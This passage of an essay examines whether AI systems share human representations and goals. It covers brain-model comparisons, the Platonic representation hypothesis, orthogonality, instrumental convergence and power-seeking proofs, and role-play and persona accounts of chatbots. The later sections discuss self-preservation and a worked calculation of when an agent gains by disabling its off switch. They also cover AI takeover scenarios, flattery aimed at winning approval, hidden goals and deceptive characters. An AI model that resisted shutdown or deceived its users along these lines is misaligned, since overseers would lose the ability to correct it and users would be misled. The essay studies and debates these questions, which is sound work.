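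Electrodes reach only a tiny sample of a brain's neurons, so the recordings might have missed the ones that match the model's unpredictable units. Muzellec and Kar checked this by predicting one monkey's neurons from another's, which worked equally well in both directions. That makes sparse recording a less likely explanation but doesn't rule it out, because both monkeys' recordings were sparse and would be expected to predict each other equally well anyway.

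Training can also change the mismatch. In *Bidirectional Representational Alignment Between Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, Kostousov, Kaushik and Laschowski (2026) trained a vision model to concentrate its activity in fewer independent directions. The share of the model's variation that macaque neurons could explain rose from 12 to 29 per cent. In the toy case, deleting colour and shininess would similarly raise the brain's average from 40 to 67 per cent. But the real model also got worse at predicting the brain. Kostousov and colleagues call this loss modest, though their formula for combining the two scores implies a fall from roughly 60 to 33 per cent.

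*Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test* (2025) proposes a stricter standard, in which a model's internal activity must differ from a brain's no more than one brain's differs from another's. This almost reverses Turing's game, in which, as Newman put it, nobody may go behind the scenes.

Muzellec and Kar also found that the model units predictable from brain activity were better guides to how people and monkeys recognize objects. Muzellec says the models "rely on internal components that the brain does not appear to use". The reverse test shows that such components exist, but it doesn't measure how much the model relies on them. To measure that, researchers have to remove parts of a model and see what it can no longer do.

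### Removing the brain-like parts

Pinier, Opiełka and colleagues (2026), in *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?*, did this with 17 language models. They used puzzles in which the task is to supply the next item in a pattern. For the pattern AAABAAA, the sequence might be "hat hat hat risk hat hat hat" and the answer "risk".

*Large Language Models Show Signs of Alignment with Human Neurocognition* (2025) describes the experiment that produced the human data. In it, 25 adults solved such puzzles with icons instead of words while the researchers tracked the participants' eye movements and recorded electrical activity from the scalp (EEG). Pinier's group used the signals from the front of the head in the 0.6 seconds after the eyes landed on each icon.

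The eight patterns formed 28 pairs. For each pair, the researchers measured how much the EEG signals differed, then did the same for each of a model's attention heads, the components that select which earlier words to draw on. A head counted as brain-like if it and the brain treated the same pairs as similar. This method compares similarities directly, so it doesn't need a linear map.

To find the heads that mattered most for the answer, the researchers copied a head's activity from an intact puzzle into a scrambled one and checked whether the right answer became more probable. A head's score on this test was almost uncorrelated with how brain-like it was, with an average correlation of 0.017 across the models.

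The researchers then switched heads off, starting with the highest-scoring, and compared the loss of accuracy with the loss from switching off the same number at random. The table shows the largest extra loss, averaged over the 17 models.

| Heads removed first | Largest extra loss (percentage points) | Share of heads removed at that point |
|---|---|---|
| Those that most raised the right answer's probability | 42.6 | 12.5% |
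| Those that best represented the pattern in any wording | 20.7 | 19.5% |
| Those most like the human EEG | 12.8 | 24.5% |

In Llama-3.1-70B, removing 125 of the 5,120 heads, chosen by their effect on the answer, cut accuracy from 71.5 per cent to below the 25 per cent expected from guessing. In 15 of the 17 models, removing the brain-like heads lowered accuracy more than removing random heads, so they contributed something, but they were far from the most important.

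Some attention heads attended mainly to the item that appeared only once, such as the B in AAABAAA. In all 17 models, these heads attended to roughly the places where people looked. Yet removing 800 of them from Llama-3.1-70B lowered its accuracy only to 63.5 per cent, while removing 800 heads at random usually lowered it below 50 per cent. The likeness to human gaze is hard to interpret because in five of the eight patterns the odd item is also the answer. People may look at it because it stands out or because they have solved the puzzle.

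The EEG signal has the same problem. Pinier's group accept that it can reflect looking and paying attention as well as reasoning. If it mostly reflects looking, it could not have identified the heads that solve the puzzle, even if people solve it the same way. So the experiment is good evidence that a brain-like part needn't be important, but poor evidence that the important parts work unlike anything in a brain. Other heads may also have made up for some of those removed.

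Merlin and Toneva reported a seemingly opposite result in *When Language Models Lose Their Mind* (2026). They trained language models to resemble recordings of people's brains less, and those models did worse on linguistic tasks than comparison models that kept the resemblance. Pinier and colleagues point out that both findings can be true. Retraining changes the whole network, and what a network needs for language in general may overlap with what a brain needs, even if the heads that most resemble one EEG signal matter little for one puzzle.

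### Plato's cave

An ambitious argument that machines will come to represent the world as we do relies on the world they learn from rather than on any similarity to the brain. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) propose that neural networks trained on different kinds of data and for different purposes are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name comes from Plato's story of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of things. On this view, photographs and sentences are like shadows of the same world, and a good enough learner can infer what that world is like from either.

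The hypothesis requires only that two networks treat the same things as similar, even if they use different numbers to represent them. If a language model represents "apple" as more like "orange" than like "lorry", a vision model should do the same with pictures. Quanta Magazine's *Distinct AI Models Seem To Converge On How They Encode Reality* (2026) describes how Huh tested five vision models and 11 language models on captioned pictures from Wikipedia. For each picture or caption, he found the ten others that a model represented as most similar (its nearest neighbours), then counted how many a vision model and a language model had in common. The overlap was greater for more capable models.

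Huh's group think this happens partly because the more tasks a system takes on, the fewer representations will work for all of them. Many different sketches can show the way to the pub, but a map that drivers, sailors and surveyors can also use must put things roughly where they are. The group also show that in a simplified world, certain learners would arrive at the same representation from any kind of data. In that representation, the similarity of two things equals, apart from a constant, the measure of association that Turney used on web pages.

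Applying this measure to the colours of neighbouring pixels gives a layout of colours similar to the one in human perception and the one language models learn from text. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) reasons that if brains have arrived at this representation too, the changes that improve models should also make them more like brains.

### Close neighbours and distant ones

Later tests support a weaker version of the hypothesis. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) point out that larger networks can look more alike by chance. They use more numbers to represent each item, which raises some similarity scores even for unrelated data. They also have more layers to compare, and researchers usually report the best-matching pair of layers. Gröger's group shuffled the captions to measure the scores expected by chance, then corrected for them.

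After the correction, most of the evidence for convergence in the overall layout disappeared. On one measure of that layout, the correlation between a language model's ability and its likeness to vision models fell from 0.86 to 0.45. On a measure of nearest neighbours, it stayed at about 0.85. Gröger and colleagues conclude that models increasingly place the same things near each other, but not at the same distances. They call this the Aristotelian version, after Plato's pupil.

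In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) doubt that even the neighbours agree closely. Huh's test used only 1,024 captioned pictures, so a picture of a car may be closest to another car in both models because there are few other cars to choose from. In a collection of millions, a vision model can find a car photographed from the same angle, while a language model finds a caption about the same make.

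An image model and a language model shared 13.5 per cent of their ten nearest neighbours among the 1,024 items, compared with about 1 per cent by chance, but only 0.8 per cent among 15 million items. Pairs of vision models, and pairs of language models, still shared between 35 and 62 per cent in the larger collections, so the measure could still detect similarity there. On tests of reasoning and knowledge, recent language models also did not continue the trend that Huh had found. Pictures and text seem to give models similar broad categories but different fine distinctions within them.

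Convergence may also depend on how similar the networks were to begin with. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) tested systems that learn to predict what happens next in five simulated control tasks. Those built on one family of vision network moved towards a shared structure, but a system built on an older design diverged from them. If two kinds of artificial network can develop different structures, a brain could differ from both.

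Agreement between pictures and text might also come from people rather than from the world. People decide what to photograph, how to frame it and what to mention in the caption. Models trained on these pictures and captions may be converging on what humans find worth recording. Their representations would still be humanlike, but this would give us no reason to expect the same of a machine that learned without human data.

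*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects that correlations can't settle what a network represents. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem. Suppose a unit becomes active for dogs and also for foxes at dusk. It may represent dogs and sometimes activate in error, or it may represent "dog or fox at dusk" and always activate correctly. Two networks with the same activity could therefore represent different things. The paper suggests looking at how a system uses a representation in its tasks, as Pinier's group did by switching heads off.

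### How far away is 1625?

Some likenesses go beyond objects and colours. People notice the difference between one candle and two far more easily than between 100 candles and 101. According to the Weber–Fechner law, perceived differences depend roughly on ratios, so our mental scale is logarithmic. In *The Other Mind*, Li, Yao and colleagues tested whether language models treat time this way. They asked 12 models to rate the similarity of every pair of years between 1525 and 2524 on a scale from 0 to 1.

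In the larger models, years seemed to be closer together the further they were from about 2025. For two years on the same side of 2025, the formula that best fitted most models gives the distance between them as |log(years from 2025 to the first) − log(years from 2025 to the second)|. The distance between 2015 and 2020 is log 10 − log 5, or 0.69, while the distance between 1620 and 1625 is log 405 − log 400, or 0.012. Both pairs are five years apart, but the distance between the recent pair is more than fifty times as large.

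Li's group also found neurons that responded more strongly to years than to plain numbers. In several models, these neurons were least active near the present, and their activity rose roughly logarithmically with distance from it. So the pattern appears inside the models as well as in their answers. But the researchers chose 2025 as the reference year, while a separate method put it anywhere from 2010 to 2024 in the five models where it was fairly clear. They also compared the models with a law of perception rather than with people rating the same years.

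The likeness probably comes from text, at least in part. Li and colleagues found a similar uneven spacing of years in separate software that represents the meanings of words, and concluded that the training text already contains it. This is plausible because people write much more about the differences between 2015 and 2020 than about those between 1620 and 1625. A person's sense of time also comes from waiting, remembering and growing older, none of which a model needs to learn the spacing. Li and colleagues warn that the same kind of learning could produce "alien cognitive frameworks" elsewhere.

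### Same map, different journeys

A shared representation allows two systems to take some of the same steps but doesn't require them to. Llama-3.1-8B arranges the months in a circle but doesn't count round it, so anyone who had seen only the circle would have guessed the wrong method. Under Hesse's test for a good analogy, we would need to know that the shared representation helps cause the steps, and in this case it doesn't.

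We can learn even less about motives from representations. A burglar and a night watchman may have the same plan of a building in their heads, including which window doesn't lock, but we couldn't learn from that plan what either of them wants to do about the window.

Shared concepts could still affect which goals a machine can be trained to have. Training a model to avoid harming people will be easier if something inside it already corresponds to our idea of harm. *Do deep neural networks have brain-like representations?* gives this as a reason for AI safety researchers to care about the question, though the review finds much disagreement about how to measure the similarity between networks and brains. If Koepke's finding about pictures and text also holds for people and machines, they may agree about broad categories and differ over the details. Such differences would hardly matter for the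 concept of a dog, but most difficult decisions about harm are about the details, such as whether a painful treatment or an unwelcome truth counts.

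## Would a thinking machine have to want what humans want?

A machine could understand harm in as much detail as we do and still be willing to cause it. Most people are unwilling, partly because they feel sympathy and guilt and fear getting caught. These feelings have a long evolutionary history, which no machine shares. Some writers conclude from this that we have little to fear from thinking machines, while others conclude that we have no reason to trust them.

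### Elephants and robots

In *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating*, the psychologist Steven Pinker (2015) complains that stories of robot takeovers project "a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence. He defines intelligence as the ability to find new means to a goal, and holds that the goal must come from somewhere else. He traces a despot's lust for power to natural selection, which shaped testosterone-sensitive circuits in one species of primate. He finds it telling that many people who predict disaster never imagine AI developing "along female lines", able to solve problems but with no desire to dominate anyone.

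The neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun made a similar case in 2019, in *Scientific American*'s "Don't Fear the Terminator". They argue that intelligence does not create a drive to dominate, any more than horns do. The two are easy to confuse because intelligence helped our ancestors gain status and so reproduce. Male Asian elephants often fight for dominance, while the females live in close groups without a clear hierarchy, though presumably neither sex is much cleverer than the other. AI systems never went through natural selection, so they did not need a survival instinct and can serve whatever goals we set. *The Selfish Machine* notes that, on this view, intelligent aliens might threaten us because they evolved, but our own machines would not.

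The elephants are good evidence that intelligence alone doesn't produce a drive to dominate, but not that only evolution can produce one. Setting a machine's goals is also harder than the phrase "whatever goals we set" suggests, because developers can't simply write a goal into a neural network. They reward behaviour and hope that the network learns the right goal from it.

Natural selection might also begin to act on machines. Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) notes that evolution is good at producing pests that are hard to get rid of. After centuries of effort, people have eradicated only one infectious human disease, smallpox. If AI systems copied themselves with small variations, the ones that were hardest to delete would leave the most copies, and self-preservation would spread without anyone intending it. Three biologists and AI scholars recently warned of such "evolvable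 AI" in a scientific journal. The philosopher Maarten Boudry disagrees with them in *What Does AI Want?*, where he says that AI wants "nothing much".

For now, AI looks more like a domestic animal than a pest. Human Progress' *Will Humanity Be Subjugated by Superintelligent AIs?* points out that GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by competing and reproducing in the wild. People choose which systems to develop and release, and they mostly want friendly ones. This is reassuring about traits people can observe. But a breeder who keeps only the dogs that behave well in company may still end up with dogs that steal food when left alone, and developers may likewise end up with systems that behave badly when unobserved.

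### No pity either

If machines lack a lust for power because they didn't evolve, they lack pity for the same reason. Gratitude, shame and the love of children are also plausible products of natural selection in a social species. Yudkowsky (2008) made a similar argument in a chapter on AI and global risk. He thought it a mistake to look for reasons why an arbitrary machine would be friendly. Natural selection produces very clever designs without friendliness or hatred toward anyone.

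He gives the example of old science fiction magazine covers on which a bug-eyed monster carries off a woman in a torn dress. The artist seems to have thought of the woman as simply attractive, rather than attractive to men. A giant insect with a different evolutionary history would presumably prefer other giant insects. Someone who expects every clever machine to be drawn to kindness may be making the same mistake.

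A machine's lack of an evolutionary history gives us no reason to expect it to be either cruel or kind, though developers may still be able to train it to be kind. Pinker was confident that they would build in safeguards, as engineers do with table saws and food processors, and that slow progress would leave them plenty of time. He wrote in 2015 that forecasts still put human-level AI 15 to 25 years away, as they always had, but AI has since progressed faster than he expected.

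### The orthogonality thesis

Pinker and Yudkowsky draw opposite conclusions from much the same premise, that intelligence doesn't determine what an agent wants. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) gave this premise its usual name and wording in *The Superintelligent Will*. His orthogonality thesis is that intelligence and final goals can vary independently, so an agent could have "more or less any final goal" whether it is brilliant or dim. A final goal is something an agent pursues for its own sake, while an instrumental goal is a means to something else. Bostrom imagines extremely intelligent machines whose only goal is to count the grains of sand on a Philippine island, calculate digits of pi or make paperclips.

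Bostrom argues mainly from his definition of intelligence as skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. Such skill can serve any end. A program that finds the quickest route to a hospital can do the same for a casino. He allows a few exceptions. A very simple system may not have enough memory for a complicated goal, and an intelligent agent that wanted to be stupid might soon make itself so.

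The thesis gets some support from David Hume, who thought that beliefs can't move anyone to act without a desire. If Hume was right, a machine could learn every fact about suffering and still have no motive to prevent it. But Bostrom doesn't rely on Hume. He argues that even if some beliefs can motivate by themselves, a strong enough desire might override them, or a very intelligent machine might never acquire them.

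Bostrom also borrows a character from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man who cares about his future pains in the normal way unless they will fall on a Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache next Wednesday, though he would bitterly regret the choice when Tuesday came. Parfit thought this preference irrational. Bostrom replies that the man could still plan excellently, for example by booking painful dental work for Tuesdays, and that the thesis requires only this skill at planning.

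### Could a machine think better of its goal?

Parfit's man is odd partly because he never asks whether his indifference to Tuesdays makes sense. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, argue that a truly intelligent machine would question its own goals. They accept the orthogonality thesis for instrumental intelligence, the ability to reach a given goal. But people who fear superintelligent AI also assume that it would escape human control, and Müller and Cannon think escaping would require general intelligence like ours, which includes the ability to step back from a task. For example, an adult playing chess with a small child may decide that the point is for both of them to enjoy the game, and let the child win.

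Müller and Cannon imagine a vastly improved Go program. According to people who fear such a program, it could work out that it can't win if somebody turns it off, and that killing everyone would improve its chances, but not that some things matter more than winning at Go. Müller and Cannon write that the line between what it could and couldn't work out "seems to be arbitrary."

The mathematician Olle Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, argues that a machine could consider changing its goal but would have no reason to do so. Suppose a machine that wants only paperclips wonders whether to preserve ecosystems instead. Its only standard for comparing the two goals is the number of paperclips each would produce, so it should nearly always keep the goal it has. It could also know exactly which acts break the Ten Commandments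 and still commit them, just as a scholar can be an expert on a religion without practising it.

Häggström describes cases in which the machine would change its goal. Suppose a more powerful machine threatens to destroy every paperclip unless the paperclip machine adopts ecosystem preservation as its goal, and promises it 10¹⁷ paperclips if it agrees. The paperclip machine would agree, because that would lead to more paperclips.

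This is a good reply about agents with a single fixed goal by which they judge everything else. Häggström admits that it is somewhat circular, because it assumes that a highly intelligent agent could have such a goal, which is part of the dispute. People don't seem to have one. Someone torn between a career and a sick parent may decide by asking what kind of person they want to be, which is a third thing they care about. A machine with equally mixed aims could revise them in the same way. But the result would depend on what it cared about at the start, so reflection wouldn't guarantee that it arrived at human values.

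A thinking machine might come to want what humans want if there were moral truths for it to discover. Immanuel Kant held that more rational beings see more clearly what is right and are better motivated to do it. Häggström points out that this hope depends on three controversial claims all being true: there are objective moral truths, any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn them, and any agent that learns them will act on them. A person who sincerely believes that eating meat is wrong but eats it anyway seems to be a counterexample to the third claim.

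Even if all three claims are true, we might not like the result. Suppose morality requires as much pleasure as possible. Human brains are surely not the most efficient way of turning matter into pleasure, so a perfectly moral machine might replace us with something better at it. Müller and Cannon accept that a superintelligent being might come to favour human extinction on ethical grounds, though they add that this need not harm anyone.

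Pinker objects more bluntly, in a passage reprinted in ArtsJournal's *Afraid The Robots Will Take Over?* He calls a machine that made paperclips regardless of everything else artificially stupid, and doubts that an advanced society would ever build one. Such a machine would certainly serve its owners stupidly, but that doesn't mean it would be bad at achieving its goal, which is the only kind of stupidity the thesis rules out.

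Pinker's doubt about whether anyone would build such a machine is more important, because the orthogonality thesis concerns only what is possible. Ernest Vincent Wright published a novel without the letter *e* in 1939, but nobody expects the next novel they open to be like that. In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow thinks it reasonable to suppose that a machine trained for a task is more likely to want to do that task than to want any of the countless alternatives.

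Bostrom could agree. In a footnote he describes the thesis as a claim about logical possibility, and he suggests predicting a machine's goals from what its designers intend, provided they know how to build those goals in. The thesis is useful mainly against the view that intelligence guarantees decency. He went further in claiming that an AI with a simple goal, such as counting sand, would be easier to create than one with human-like values. This was plausible when people pictured programmers writing the goal by hand. It is much less obvious for a system that starts by learning to predict human writing, which contains far more about human values than about counting sand.

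### Fetching the coffee

Bostrom thinks we can predict some of what a machine would do even if it could want almost anything. According to his instrumental convergence thesis, achieving certain intermediate goals would raise an agent's chances of success for a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He lists staying in operation, keeping one's present goals, becoming more intelligent, improving technology and acquiring resources.

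The computer scientist Stuart Russell, whom Müller and Cannon quote, gives the example of a robot that "can't fetch the coffee if it's dead". Wanting to fetch the coffee is enough to give the robot a reason to stay alive, even if nobody gave it a fear of death. Stephen Omohundro had earlier described a chess computer that wants only to play as well as possible. It would look for more computing power and a secure electricity supply, and it would try to survive. Omohundro called these tendencies "drives", meaning that they appear unless someone explicitly counteracts them.

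Bostrom considers "drives" a misleading word because it suggests an inner urge that willpower may resist. People normally fill in their tax returns because trouble with the tax office would get in the way of nearly everything else they want, not because they have a drive to do it. A machine that protected itself for this kind of reason might look frightened without feeling fear.

Curiosity could work in a similar way. In 2025 Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book about superintelligent AI. *Curiosity Isn’t Convergent*, a page of its online supplement, describes a mind that notices how often odd discoveries turn out to be useful. That mind could then investigate strange noises as a matter of policy, "passionlessly", whereas people investigate them because evolution made them curious.

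A small calculation shows how self-protection can follow from an unrelated goal. Suppose an agent gives finishing its task a value of 1 and not finishing it a value of 0. Like Turing's pleasure and pain signals, these numbers don't presuppose any feelings. There is a 10 per cent chance that someone will switch the agent off before it finishes. It can prevent this, but the effort costs it 0.02. Its two options are worth:

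- leaving the switch alone: 0.9 × 1 = 0.9
- disabling the switch: 1 − 0.02 = 0.98

The agent gains 0.08 by disabling the switch. The calculation doesn't include the task, so the result is the same whether the agent is making coffee or looking for a cure for malaria. The agent gains from disabling the switch whenever the chance of shutdown, multiplied by the value it would lose if shut down, is greater than the value it gives up to disable the switch.

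Raising the penalty for disabling the switch above 0.1 reverses the result. At a penalty of 0.15, disabling the switch is worth 0.85, so the agent leaves it on. The penalty can include anything the agent objects to, such as wasting time or disobeying its owner. An agent that assigned disobedience a penalty of 0.5 would leave the switch on even with a 40 per cent chance of shutdown.

The result also fails if shutdown doesn't prevent the goal from being achieved. Suppose the agent's goal is for the coffee to arrive, whoever brings it, and a second robot will take over at once if somebody switches off the first. Leaving the switch alone is then worth 1 and disabling it is worth 0.98, so the agent does better by leaving it alone. A person afraid of dying, by contrast, would take little comfort in knowing that someone else would finish their work.

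The agent also has no reason to resist once the coffee has arrived, unless it can't be sure the coffee is there. Bostrom imagines a machine whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. After making them, it might recount them, check the count, and keep acquiring resources for more checks. Each check would be worth less than the one before, but if checking had no downside and the machine had nothing better to do, it would never stop.

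### Counting goals

The calculation covers many tasks but assumes the cost stays low for all of them. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, tried to prove a more general result about how often an agent's goals give it reason to stay on. They modelled the world as a set of states, each with a reward, and considered an agent that always takes the course with the greatest total reward.

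In a simplified case, an agent stands at a fork. One path leads to "off", where it stays for good. The other leads to a corridor with three rooms, and the agent can settle permanently in any one of them. There are 24 ways to assign four different rewards to these four endings, and "off" gets the highest reward in only 6. In the other 18, an agent that cares about the long run takes the corridor. These counts are the same whatever the sizes of the four rewards.

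Turner and his co-authors mean something like this when they write that agents "tend to" avoid shutdown. They proved that, in environments with suitable symmetries, at least half of the ways of redistributing the rewards favour keeping options open. A later paper, *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), raised this share to at least three quarters for one small example. It also suggests that perhaps only one set of rewards in a million would make dying at once the best choice in the video game Pac-Man.

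The power in these titles is a technical quantity:

power = [(1 − γ) / γ] × the average of (*V* − *R*)

*V* is the total reward the agent can collect from its present state onwards if it acts as well as possible, and *R* is the reward for its present state. The number γ, between 0 and 1, is how much a reward counts if it comes one step later. The average is taken over all the rewards the agent might have. If every reward is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, the power of being off is 0.5, because the agent can get only the reward for being off, which averages 0.5. The power of standing in the corridor is 0.75, the average reward for the best of three rooms.

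In this sense, someone with three restaurants nearby has more power than someone with one, whether or not either wants to rule the world. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), stresses that the results come from the structure of the environment and not from anthropomorphism. That is a strength, but it also means the proofs don't show that agents would want power over people. Turner and colleagues only conjectured that agents would gather resources at the expense of others.

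David Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, uses an imaginary place called Dreamland to show how much the argument depends on the number of endings each path has. Suppose engineers add a third path to the fork, leading to thirty harmless states in which the agent counts sheep and from which it can never return to the rest of the world. Dreamland now has 30 of the 34 endings, so by the same reasoning as before, it would hold the best card for about 88 per cent of agents. Those agents would go there and stay, which would make Dreamland an effective substitute for an off switch.

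One could object that a sensible agent would see the thirty states as much the same and value them alike. If so, the number of states is a poor guide to what agents will do, including in the case of the three rooms. A similar difficulty arises with a random chord in a circle, where the probabilities depend on how one picks the chord.

### Sia's choices

Gallow instead imagines a superintelligent agent, Sia, whose desires are unknown to us, and gives every possible course of events its own random value. The agent at the fork cares only about where it ends up, but Sia may also care about how she gets there, so she might love or hate disabling switches. So for any single choice between two acts, she is equally likely to prefer either one, even if one would keep her running.

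Gallow distinguishes what is useful to have from what is worth pursuing. Being a billionaire would help him achieve his ends, but he doesn't intend to try, because he values the time it would take more than the money. Some people have told him that such costs would be low for a superintelligence. He answers that a cost is just something an agent doesn't want, so to assume the costs are low is to assume something about the agent's desires. The worked example included such an assumption, since it fixed the cost at 0.02.

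He does find three biases in Sia's choices, even with random desires:

- She leans towards acts with predictable results. The value of a gamble is an average over many outcomes, so it tends to be middling, while a sure thing is more often the best option on offer (and more often the worst).
- In many simple decisions she is more likely than not to keep her present desires, because new ones might choose something she doesn't now want.
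- She leans towards acts that lead to more choices later. If she can take one prize today or wait and pick from three others, today's prize has to beat all three.

The last of these agrees with Turner's result, but Gallow shows that it differs from a wish to survive. Suppose Sia can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play a round of Russian roulette. If she lives, she gets the same choice again. Only one plan takes the safe option immediately, and all the others begin with pulling the trigger, so if her desires are random, she will probably pull it.

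The biases can also conflict. Seizing power may open up more choices, but it leaves a lot to chance, because people are likely to fight back in unpredictable ways. Gallow was asked online which effect would be stronger in a particular case, and he replied that he had no idea. He adds that a bias may be slight. For example, people asked for a number between one and a billion are more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, though both answers are unlikely.

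Even the bias towards keeping one's desires is disputed. In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler argue that an agent can be rational about means without preserving its goals. In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin argues that Bostrom needs an account of what it is to promote a goal. Making the goal more likely may not be enough. Buying a lottery ticket slightly raises one's chance of becoming rich, but few people would call it a way of pursuing wealth.

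Gallow's criticism is convincing against the claim that almost any goal makes a machine dangerous, but it is less relevant to machines that people would actually build. He assumes random desires only for the sake of argument, whereas developers select for systems that complete tasks and get round obstacles. This makes those systems more like the agent with the coffee than like Sia. Developers also train them to follow instructions, which should make them less inclined to interfere with an off switch. Whether a system resists shutdown then depends on how strongly it has learnt each of these tendencies, which we can't determine by counting possible goals.

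### What to expect from language models

The argument from evolution implies that language models won't have our urge to survive or dominate. But their training text is full of such urges, because humans, who evolved to have them, wrote it. A model could learn to act like a character who is afraid of dying, even though natural selection didn't give it that fear. Bostrom considered machines that inherit human motives, but he was thinking of detailed copies of human brains, and he warned that the copying might corrupt those motives.

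The orthogonality thesis predicts almost nothing about a particular model. It implies only that a more capable model won't necessarily have better goals.

Instrumental convergence predicts that a model working towards a goal will be most inclined to avoid shutdown when shutdown would stop the work, when avoiding it is easy, and when training has given the model little reason not to. The inclination should disappear if another copy will finish the job. A model imitating a frightened person might resist shutdown even then, so experiments could in principle distinguish between the two explanations.

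Yudkowsky and Soares expect a thinking machine's wants to be less human. They argue that training rewards behaviour, and that many different drives can produce the same behaviour while training lasts. Evolution favoured ancestors who liked sweet, energy-rich food, but their descendants invented sweeteners with no energy in them. Similarly, a model that is pleasant in training might turn out to want something strange once it has more options. If it were also far more capable than we are, it would have instrumental reasons to take resources we need. On this view, the pleasant behaviour of current models is weak evidence about what their successors will want.

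Thorstad thinks such arguments move too quickly from a slightly wrong goal to a catastrophic one. Money would help him with many of his aims, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. To expect disaster, we have to assume that a machine would seek power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity, and that nothing else it valued would stop it.

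He also doubts that language models would misunderstand us as badly as the machines in the classic examples. In Russell's example, a superintelligent system told to cure cancer as fast as possible gives everyone tumours so that it can test more drugs. Thorstad proposed this to GPT-4o, by then an old model, which refused on the ground that the aim was to reduce suffering. The reply is good evidence that such a model can grasp what people mean by an instruction, but much weaker evidence of what it would do, since a system that had learnt to predict decent people's answers would reply the same way whether or not it cared about suffering.

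Simpler systems have learnt the wrong goal. Researchers trained one to open chests with keys, but it learnt to pursue the keys themselves. Where keys were plentiful, it collected them and ignored the chests. Thorstad expects such errors to become rarer as training covers more situations, and notes that any current language model can explain why hoarding keys is a mistake. That is true, but many people make mistakes they can explain equally well, so the ability to explain this one does not show that a model would avoid it.

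## What goals do machines trained on human text show?

Suppose a language model calls a weak business plan excellent. It may be playing a character like the many people in its training text who praise their friends' bad ideas. If so, the praise should stop when the model plays someone else, such as a bank manager. More generally, its motives should resemble those of people or fictional characters, even when those motives don't benefit the model.

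Reward training may instead have given the model an aim of its own. Human judges tend to like praise, so the model may have learnt to seek approval whichever character it plays. If so, it would be more generous when playing a bank manager than a real bank manager would be, and it might find ways of winning approval that wouldn't occur to a kind friend.

A third possibility is that the model has a humanlike character, but processes quite unlike ours determine when it appears and what purpose it serves. The network might present a flattering friend only to users who return more often when flattered, even though the friend does not care whether they return. Someone who understood the character perfectly would still sometimes fail to predict what the model does.

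Part of this third hypothesis is hardly in doubt, since Claude 3.5 Haiku said it added numbers the way schoolchildren do while its network used a different method. But novelists' brains don't work like their plots either, so this mismatch doesn't settle whether the underlying processes only portray the character or also pursue goals the character doesn't have.

### Playing a part

In 2023 Murray Shanahan and colleagues proposed thinking of a chatbot as playing a role. On their account, the model maintains a range of characters that fit the conversation so far, rather than settling on one at the start, and the range narrows as the conversation goes on. They illustrated this with the game of twenty questions. A person normally chooses an object before the questions begin, but a model may not have done so. If the user regenerates the model's last reply, it may reveal a different object that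 also fits the earlier answers.

A chatbot could therefore beg not to be switched off without being afraid, since fiction is full of machines that plead for their lives.

Describing a model's behavior as role-play is only partly reassuring, because a model that plays a thief while connected to a bank account may really move the money. The role-play account also explains little about what post-training does. A chatbot that keeps the same manner across millions of conversations seems to have settled on one role, and we would like to know how it acquired that role and whether it acquired anything else in the process.

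Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), who all work at Anthropic, propose in *The Persona Selection Model* that pretraining teaches a network to simulate many characters, much as an author can, and that post-training selects and refines one of them, which they call the Assistant. They say the general idea isn't new. We can sensibly discuss the Assistant's motives, just as we can discuss Hamlet's, but we shouldn't assume that the network itself has human motives.

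Some of the evidence comes from models speaking as if they were human. A Claude model running a vending business told a customer that it would deliver the goods in person, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. Another, asked why humans crave sugar, wrote about "our ancestors". Developers had no obvious reason to reward either remark in training, but both are natural for a character put together from human writing.

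In another case, researchers wrote the start of Claude Opus 4's reasoning, including words about not revealing "my secret goal of". The model continued with "making paperclips", the standard example in stories of AI takeover. Because the researchers' words called for a secret goal, the reply is poor evidence that the model had one. It does suggest that models draw on such stories when a text requires a motive for an AI.

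Marks and colleagues also cite an experiment by Tice and colleagues, who varied how often the pretraining text described AI systems behaving badly or well. After post-training, the assistant behaved worse when the text had included more descriptions of bad behaviour, and better when it had included more descriptions of good behaviour. This is much stronger evidence than the blazer example, because the researchers changed the text themselves and observed the effect.

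### What might lie behind the character

Models also make mistakes that no ordinary person would make, such as writing that 9.11 is greater than 9.9. Marks and colleagues attribute these to the limits of the network, just as an author who believes that water boils at 50°C will write characters who believe it too, without meaning them to be ignorant. That explanation is reasonable in a single case, but a theory that counts humanlike behaviour as evidence and explains away the rest as faulty execution risks fitting any behaviour. Marks and colleagues say it would count against the theory if a model's text served some purpose other than portraying the character, as if an author were using a character's lines to send coded messages.

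They give the example of a network that can play Alice, whose knowledge runs to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. If developers train it to be knowledgeable but to deny knowing about the 2024 Olympics, it could learn to play an Alice who lies, or to switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. The user gets a false impression either way, but in the second case neither character has lied, so studying their honesty would not reveal the problem.

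Other people go further and picture the network as a shoggoth, a monster from H. P. Lovecraft's stories. On this view, the network has aims of its own and wears the Assistant as a mask. At the opposite extreme is the view that the network is like the laws of physics in a simulated world. It makes the Assistant's actions possible but has no aims.

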